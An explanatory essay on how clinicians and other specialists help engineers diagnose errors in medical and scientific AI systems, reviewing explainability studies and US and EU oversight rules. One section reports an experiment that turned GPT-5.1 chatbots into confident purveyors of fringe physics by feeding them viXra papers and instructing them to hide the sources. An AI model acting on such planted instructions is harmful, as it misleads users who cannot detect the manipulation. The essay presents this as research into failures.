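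Social scientists who use language models in their research have given each other advice on the problem. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, list four possible reasons for a failure:

- No language model can do the task.
- This particular model can't do it.
- The model could do it, but training meant to make it helpful and harmless gets in the way.
- The researcher wrote a poor prompt.

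They warn against *overinterpretation*, such as treating the result of a bad prompt as proof that language models can't do something. *Underinterpretation* is the opposite mistake of continuing to rewrite the prompt for a model that will never manage the task. They add that one success can show that a model has an ability, but one failure can't rule it out. The rule is useful, but one success on a yes-or-no question may be luck. Their list also suits a researcher prompting a bare model better than it suits a hospital. A physician who used it for the warfarin answer would never consider the truncated drug list or the failed search.

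*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how language models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Members of the profession, who were well placed to assess the models' written judgments, found "cardinal errors" of legal logic and procedure. The paper also concludes that language models can quote legal norms but can't yet apply them coherently to particular disputes. Faulty exam answers can't establish that claim about the models' capabilities unless the researchers rule out the prompt, the documents and the choice of model as causes.

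Professional vocabulary can make a description of an error sound like an explanation. Doctors call it *anchoring* when a colleague fixes on a first impression and ignores later evidence. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that language models show a similar pattern, plausibly because of what the prompt contains and the order it comes in. A doctor might overcome anchoring by asking for a second opinion, while an engineer might try moving the blood test above the referral letter in the model's prompt. A physician who writes "anchoring" on a grading form has described the model's error well, but the word suggests a human cause that may not apply.

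### Physicists and the fringe papers

*Large language models eroding science understanding* describes an unusually clear case in which experts could recognise errors whose cause was hidden from users. Collins, Thorne and three colleagues built two chatbots from the standard GPT-5.1 model, one for questions about gravitational waves and one for the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. Without retraining the model, they gave each chatbot ten papers from viXra, an online archive for alternative physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative.

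Two physicists on the team marked the answers out of ten, giving the ordinary chatbot's answers between 6 and 10 and the altered chatbots' answers between 0 and 2. One altered chatbot said that the fine-structure constant could be derived from the best way of packing spheres, a connection that physicists don't accept. The team's non-physicists admitted that they couldn't have told the difference without help.

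A physicist who came across one of these chatbots would see that the physics was wrong, but the set-up "would be invisible to a new user". The researchers had also told the chatbots not to compare the papers with mainstream work or give references that led back to viXra. This removed the clues experts normally use to recognise fringe science, such as the journal and the authors. From the answers alone, the physicist could just as easily suspect the model's training, a bad web search or a developer with odd views.

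The researchers themselves knew the cause because they had introduced it. Their counterfactual test compared the same model with and without the papers. The result is convincing even though the markers had chosen the papers and written the questions, because a drop from at least 6 to at most 2 is too large to put down to harsh marking. But the researchers added the papers and the instructions together. A third chatbot with the papers and no instruction to trust them would have shown how much each contributed.

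An informal test in the same paper is harder to explain. The team asked several unaltered models to write up the LIGO detectors' discovery of a neutron star 10 times as heavy as the sun, orbiting a black hole 1,000 times as heavy as the sun. Only one or two pointed out that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 suns, and none noticed that LIGO couldn't detect such a system. The team suggests that the models had seen little discussion of such questions. But the prompt presented the discovery as fact and asked for a journal article, which may have made the models less likely to question it. Asking them directly whether LIGO could detect the system would help separate the two explanations.

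### Thirteen kinds of failure

Collins, Thorne and two colleagues have since sorted the failures of language models into 13 kinds. Three concern reflexivity (roughly, the ability to examine one's own claims), four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The researchers trace the failures mainly to where models get their information. They think people learn how to judge whether evidence is good enough, and when to admit uncertainty, through their upbringing, school and the communities they belong to (Cardiff Metropolitan University, *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models*, 2026). Language models learn from internet text without that experience.

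Most of a scheme like this describes failures rather than their causes. Two outputs can both be labeled "technical mistake" even if the mistakes came from different components. The warfarin omission would get the same label whether the drug list or the search caused it.

The researchers use the term *response imperative* for a model's tendency to answer whether or not it has a reliable basis. This tendency comes closer to a cause. A chatbot that had it would reassure the woman even if its list of her medicines were incomplete. An engineer could test this by removing medicines from the list and counting how often the chatbot asks for more information. But the tendency also needs an explanation, which may be that feedback rewarded confident answers.

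The claim that models fail because they lack socialisation is causal, but it applies to every answer a model gives, so it can't explain why the chatbot warned one patient about her antibiotic and not another. It might explain why such errors are common across all models. Testing it would require a model that had been socialised in a community, and nobody has one. The narrower claim, that bad sources produce bad answers, did pass a test when the ten fringe papers ruined the chatbots' answers about physics.

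### What specialists do better than engineers

An engineer can't look for a cause until somebody has said what went wrong. For *VeriLLMed* (2026), researchers met five experienced language model developers every two weeks for six months while designing a tool for finding faults in medical models. Two of the developers said they often had to consult medical references or ask an expert before they could judge whether a model's inference was plausible. An engineer who traced the warfarin answer step by step might see nothing wrong.

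A specialist is more helpful the more precisely she describes the error. An engineer who is told only "Bad answer" doesn't know what to search for, but one who is told "It treats her as though she takes no other medicines" has reason to check the drug list. The complaint that Hyperscribe had confused a patient with her father was similarly precise, and the developers traced the error.

Specialists can also say which errors matter most. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared automated graders with clinicians on whether medical answers were complete. In roughly 80% of the cases where a grader marked an answer incomplete and the clinician disagreed, the problems it flagged were unrelated to anything the clinician had raised. Giving the graders examples seems to have helped them find omissions but not judge how serious those omissions were. The graders were language models, but an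 engineer with no medical training would have similar trouble deciding which of 50 omissions to investigate first. Specialists' rankings are open to dispute, since the three psychiatrists agreed poorly about the severity of harm.

The developers who worked on *VeriLLMed* also wanted to see patterns across many cases, because a single error gave them little idea of what to fix. Specialists are good at recognising such patterns in their own terms. After a few hundred conversations, a physician might notice that the chatbot overlooks interactions mostly in patients who take a dozen medicines. A pharmacist might notice that it misses warfarin and verapamil but never amiodarone. Neither needs to know that the record software cuts off its alphabetical list of medicines after ten items, but an engineer who heard both observations would probably check that list first.

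A pattern in the failures can suggest a cause but doesn't prove it. Patients with long drug lists tend to be older and sicker, and they may ask harder questions, so the length of the list might not be the cause. The engineer can test this by restoring the missing medicines to the same conversations and running them again.

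## What helps a specialist find the cause?

The physician who spots the warfarin error cannot tell from the chatbot's answer alone what caused it. Researchers have tried several kinds of help, each of which gives her different information.

| Form of help | What the specialist sees | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | Which part of an image influenced the verdict | What it was about that part that mattered |
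| Written explanation | Reasons for the verdict, in the language of her field | Whether those reasons had anything to do with it |
| Altered cases | Two versions of a case that get different verdicts | What the difference is, in her field's terms |
| Her field's decision rules | The step at which the system's answers break a rule | Why the system broke it |
| Joint review with engineers | Many failures together, and the results of tests | Which failures belong together |

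### Highlighting

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced an AI model's prediction. In a 2023 JAMA paper, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe how 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged the causes of acute respiratory failure in real patients' cases. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

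Clinicians saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model in three of those six cases and, in the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

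| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, which is not a statistically significant improvement. The plausible range runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have recovered more than half of the loss or none of it.

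Some heatmaps clearly marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But to benefit, a clinician had to notice that the colour lay over bone, remember that thin bones go with old age, and infer that the model was reacting to age. She saw only three biased cases, so she had little chance to see the pattern. The researchers also asked her to diagnose the patient, not to find what was wrong with the model. The study therefore measures whether heatmaps prevent bad decisions, which is only indirect evidence about whether they help people find a fault.

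Heatmaps add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and highlighting. The last increase was not statistically significant.

Clinicians are much better at finding the cause when the influential feature already has a name than when it is only a coloured patch on an X-ray. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from hundreds of facts in patients' records. A visit from a priest was one strong predictor of imminent death. A nurse would see at once why the prediction worked, and why it might stop working in a hospital with different habits about calling a priest.

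### Written explanations

A language model can put an explanation into words. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations with heatmaps, sets of similar images, and predictions shown only with the model's confidence. In the first of two experiments, 623 members of the public looked at 12 skin photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was wrong about two of the photographs.

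| Change in the public's accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. In every row, the loss is between 1.6 and 1.7 times the gain. We would expect this if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell when it was mistaken. Written explanations still had the best average result, but only because the AI was right five times out of six.

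This is less surprising given how the researchers produced the explanations. One model classified the photograph, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for the classification. GPT-4V had no access to the first model's calculations, so it could only justify the answer. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but there is no evidence that it influenced the classifier.

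In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the diseases in 12 photographs, choosing from hundreds of possibilities. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians. That may be partly true, but without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't fall much further.

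The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, and a larger share of the students "deferred" to the AI. However, the researchers counted anyone who was right only when the AI was right as deferential. A student who couldn't diagnose any of the photographs alone would fit that description, even if she had thought hard about each of the AI's suggestions.

Written explanations had one benefit for the physicians, which was a better sense of when they might be wrong. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with a written explanation and 0.08 without AI. That could help a grader decide which cases to pass to a colleague, but it doesn't show her what went wrong inside the system.

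Having specialists approve the explanations in advance wouldn't solve the problem either. When three dermatologists scored the explanations, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.42 on correctness and 0.37 on informativeness. They could judge whether an explanation fitted the photograph, but not whether it gave the classifier's reasons.

### Altering an image until the verdict changes

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five programs that classify skin lesions, including two smartphone apps available to the public. They altered images until a program's classification changed, rather than looking for the part of an image that mattered, and then asked dermatologists what was different about the altered images.

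The procedure had six steps:

1. The researchers trained a generative model, a program that produces images, to alter skin images for one particular classifier.
2. From each original, this model made two versions of the same lesion. The classifier called one benign and the other malignant.
3. The researchers discarded pairs that fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold, and dermatologists rejected images with obvious flaws.
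4. Two dermatologists independently looked at each remaining pair in random order, without knowing which version was which. They chose the one that looked more like melanoma and described every difference they saw.
5. After each dermatologist had described 100 pairs, the team grouped similar descriptions. "Skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" became one term. The dermatologists could still add new ones.
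6. The team counted how often each difference appeared for each classifier, and whether it appeared more in the benign or the malignant versions.

The later steps are useful only if the first one works. The researchers trained the generative model to meet three requirements: the altered image had to look real, it had to get the intended score from the classifier, and the model had to be able to turn it back into something close to the original. They cut the weight on the third requirement from 100 to 3 so that people could see the changes. They also modified an older version of the technique, which could alter features that had no effect on the classifier. Without that modification, a dermatologist might have described one of those features instead of one the classifier used.

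The dermatologists' part was manageable, at roughly 24 hours of work each. The final set had 192 originals for each of five classifiers, or 960 pairs, and 20 pairs took about half an hour.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. But the classifiers responded to the skin around the lesion too, including its hair, brown spots and texture. Several responded to how pink the whole image was, which depends largely on lighting and camera settings. One app wrongly classified a harmless lesion as malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves.

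The researchers then tested one of these findings directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 images and running the classifiers again. Making the images pinker moved one classifier's output towards benign and another's towards malignant, as expected from the dermatologists' descriptions. They tested only colour this way because they had no reliable method for changing a feature such as an irregular pigment pattern by itself.

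### Why it worked

A heatmap would probably have missed most of these features. Pigment, texture and border all occupy the same part of the image, so highlighting that part doesn't show which of them mattered. Pinkness covers the whole image, so there is no specific area to highlight.

A specialist can't work out from a single case what would have changed the classifier's verdict, but the altered pairs let her see it. The generative model didn't label its changes, and an engineer might have described one as "a bit blotchier". The dermatologists could name the feature that had changed, say whether their profession uses it to diagnose melanoma, and recognise when a classifier counted it towards the wrong diagnosis.

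One classifier, ModelDerm, treated darker lesions as less dangerous in images from a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument that dermatologists use. The dermatologists recognised that this was backwards. Knowing that the developers had trained ModelDerm only on ordinary photographs suggested a possible reason. Testing it would require retraining the classifier with dermatoscope images.

The review of medical imaging describes no study that compared the two methods with the same specialists. The closest comparison it describes randomly assigned 118 people to see altered images or one of two kinds of highlighting. Those who saw altered images scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants weren't experts. Trust is also a doubtful measure of success, since members of the public in Xu and colleagues' study trusted explanations that misled them.

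The method has limits. The generative model sometimes changed several things at once. Darker surrounding skin made some classifiers more likely to predict cancer, but DeGrave and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was skin tone or lighting. Dermatologists can only report differences that they notice and can describe, so they would miss a pattern with no equivalent in human vision. The researchers also needed complete copies of the classifiers, which some developers refused to provide.

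### Altering text

The same approach should work for a language model, and in some ways text is easier to alter. An engineer can delete one sentence from the warfarin patient's record and leave the rest unchanged. Afolabi and colleagues similarly added false hints to exam questions.

The specialist has a different role with text, though. The dermatologists were the first to name the alteration in the skin images, whereas the engineer already knows that she moved warfarin to the top of the list. She may not know whether the new answer is better. One version might advise the woman to "monitor your health while taking both medicines", and another might tell her to call her doctor before taking the first tablet. An engineer could count both as warnings, but a physician would accept only the second.

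Someone also has to decide which changes to try. The generative model searched for changes that would reverse the verdict, but an engineer editing by hand tries only the ones she has thought of. A physician can suggest others, such as replacing warfarin with a newer blood thinner or making the patient 30 years younger.

Where a profession has written down its decision rules, specialists can locate an error without altering anything. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) does this for RoB 2.0, a standard tool for judging whether a clinical trial's results are likely to be biased. A reviewer answers small factual questions, follows a decision tree from those answers to a rating for each aspect of the trial, and takes the worst rating as the overall one. A model can go wrong at four levels:

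- Its answers to the small questions contradict each other.
- Its rating for one aspect doesn't follow from its own answers.
- Its ratings for the aspects are right, but it combines them wrongly.
- It overlooks the relevant evidence, or finds the evidence and still reaches the wrong conclusion.

To separate the two cases in the last level, the benchmark measures how much the model's evidence overlaps with the reference evidence. It divides the number of items that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either, and 0.8 counts as enough. If the reference has four passages and the model cites those four and one more, the overlap is 4/5, or 0.8, so a wrong verdict would count as a failure of reasoning. If the model cites only two of the four, the overlap is 0.5, and the engineer should look first at how the model finds evidence.

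The second level also catches right answers that the model's own work doesn't support. If the small answers imply "high risk" but the model correctly writes "low risk", something other than the stated steps produced the rating. A specialist couldn't learn this from the final rating alone, but still can't tell which component is at fault. The check also requires explicit rules, which tax law and drug dosing often have but psychotherapy mostly doesn't.

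### Reviewing failures together

Engineers and specialists can also go through a system's failures together, a practice called *error analysis*. Specialists write free-form notes on what is wrong with each bad answer, the team groups the notes, and engineers propose and test a cause for each group.

Experts' notes give an engineer somewhere to start, but she has to rerun the failed conversations to sort them by cause. Suppose physicians write notes on 60 of the warfarin chatbot's bad answers. In 25 cases they write that the chatbot ignored another medicine, and in 15 that it recommended the wrong dose. The engineer suspects that the record software is cutting off long lists of medicines. She restores the full lists and reruns all 60 conversations several times, along with a set of good answers to make sure that they stay good. This fixes 18 of the 25 answers that ignored a medicine. It also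 fixes 6 of the 15 wrong doses, because the right dose depended on a drug that had been missing from the list. The same fault had therefore caused two kinds of clinical error, and the other seven ignored medicines must have a different cause.

Specialists notice things that developers miss. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a developer and domain experts labelled errors in a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. Of their 49 different labels, 20 came from both sides, 14 from the developer alone, and 15 from the experts alone, so either side working alone would have missed about 30%. Some of that difference may have nothing to do with profession, because two developers would also have produced different lists. Having a second developer label the same answers would help to check this.

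The team later dropped the label "misleading" because it described a consequence that many different errors can have. Specialists' notes often need this kind of sorting, which separates errors from their consequences.

Free notes can also give a distorted picture of which errors are common. For *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of nutrition questions in Indonesian, three experts wrote 53 optional notes about 37 of 50 answers. One expert wrote 36 of the notes and the others wrote 9 and 8, so a category of error could look common because it bothered the expert who wrote the most. The notes were sorted into nine categories, two of which had no match in the automated grader's findings. One of these was departures from the standard way dietitians record a diagnosis. The 50 answers also came from 20 different systems, so an engineer would have had only two or three from each, far too few to diagnose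 any of the systems.

*From Scores to Steps* (2025) compared how people and a language model labelled mistakes in medical calculations. The people often settled on the most noticeable mistake, while the model checked each category separately. The most noticeable mistake may result from an earlier, less obvious one, as when a wrong patient weight leads to an absurd dose. Organisers can ask specialists to list every error in order, or use a language model to suggest others for them to confirm.

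Relying on a language model alone to find the cause is riskier. *LiveMedBench* used GPT-4.1 to sort each leading model's 100 worst answers into seven "root causes". GPT-4.1 attributed 35–48% to neglect of the patient's context, 22–32% to applying guidelines too broadly, and no more than about 8% each to invented facts and gaps in knowledge. *LiveMedBench* concludes that models have the medical facts but fail to adapt them to the patient. That could well be right, but GPT-4.1 assigned the labels by reading the answers, and nobody tested them by changing the suspected causes.

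No published trial seems to have tested whether joint review leads to better repairs. The evidence comes from individual projects, such as Hyperscribe, where complaints fell after developers followed up a clinician's report. A trial would be fairly simple to run. One group of engineers could receive specialists' notes and another only their scores, and both could have a week to repair the same system. The organisers would then compare the two repaired versions on new cases.

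### How much machine learning does a specialist need?

The dermatologists needed almost no machine learning for their part of the audit, because the researchers had turned a technical question into one about skin. A specialist needs to know more of it to propose causes herself. To argue with engineers about those causes, she would need something close to interactional expertise, which takes years of conversation to acquire.

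For joint review, a domain expert mainly needs to know that a model's answers vary between runs, that the model may not have received all the information the user assumes it has, that its explanation of a mistake may be wrong, and that bad answers are hard to interpret without good ones for comparison.

A few hours should be enough to teach these points, but specialists who know them may still not apply them. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken a 20-hour AI course and still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also tested whether physicians could diagnose patients, not whether they could find the cause of ChatGPT's errors.

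A direct test would use chatbots with known faults. Researchers could shorten the drug list in one, disable the document search in another and add a bad instruction to a third. They would train a randomly chosen half of a group of physicians, give all the physicians the same logs, and ask them which component had failed in each chatbot. With five possible faults, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

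Training can't replace the logs, so an organisation with a limited budget would probably gain more from giving a physician those logs and an engineer to ask than from sending her on a longer course.

### What American regulators assume

US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software is intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. In January 2026, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices published non-binding guidance on how developers can meet this condition (FDA, 2026).

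It recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, what data its developers used and how well it performed in studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. The exemption doesn't cover software for urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

The recommendation about missing data fits the evidence well. If the chatbot displayed "10 medicines received" beside its answer, a physician could compare that number with the patient's record and see for herself that the list had been cut short. The general account of the software would be less useful because it would be the same for a good answer and a bad one.

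The guidance is less convincing about what review achieves. FDA recognises automation bias and warns that it increases when time is short. But faulty advice seems to have misled the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study even though they had about 12 minutes for each case. The legal criterion is whether developers *intend* to enable review, and FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can do the review. A stricter test would plant errors and count how many of them clinicians find.

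The experiments with X-rays and skin photographs aren't directly relevant to this exemption, because software that analyses medical images is a device in any case. Software that advises patients is also a device, so the chatbot in the warfarin example couldn't use the exemption. A version for physicians might qualify, because the guidance includes drug interaction warnings among its examples.

### What European regulators assume

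The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems and the organisations that use them, called deployers. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

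These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as helping courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also changed a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must support their staff's learning, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

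Article 26 doesn't define "necessary competence". A hospital could reasonably appoint an experienced physician who knows nothing about machine learning. She would be well placed to override a bad recommendation, since she only needs to recognise that it is bad. Noticing and correcting a malfunction is harder, because she may see only one wrong answer at a time. If the Act requires one person to do both jobs, it requires more than the evidence supports, but a physician and an engineer could share them.

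Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between suppliers and deployers and that its awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. Even a physician who knows that people trust machines too much may not know which of today's 40 recommendations to doubt. Recording her own view before she sees each recommendation would probably help more. In Xu and colleagues' study, a larger share of physicians deferred to the AI when they saw its answer first, especially when it came with a written explanation, but their final accuracy was no different.

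Article 26's rule on records may do more to help find the cause of an error. Deployers of a high-risk system must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. An engineer with the log of the warfarin conversation could see that the list of medicines stopped at the tenth. But the article doesn't require the hospital to show the log to the physician who reported the error, or to tell her what the engineer found.
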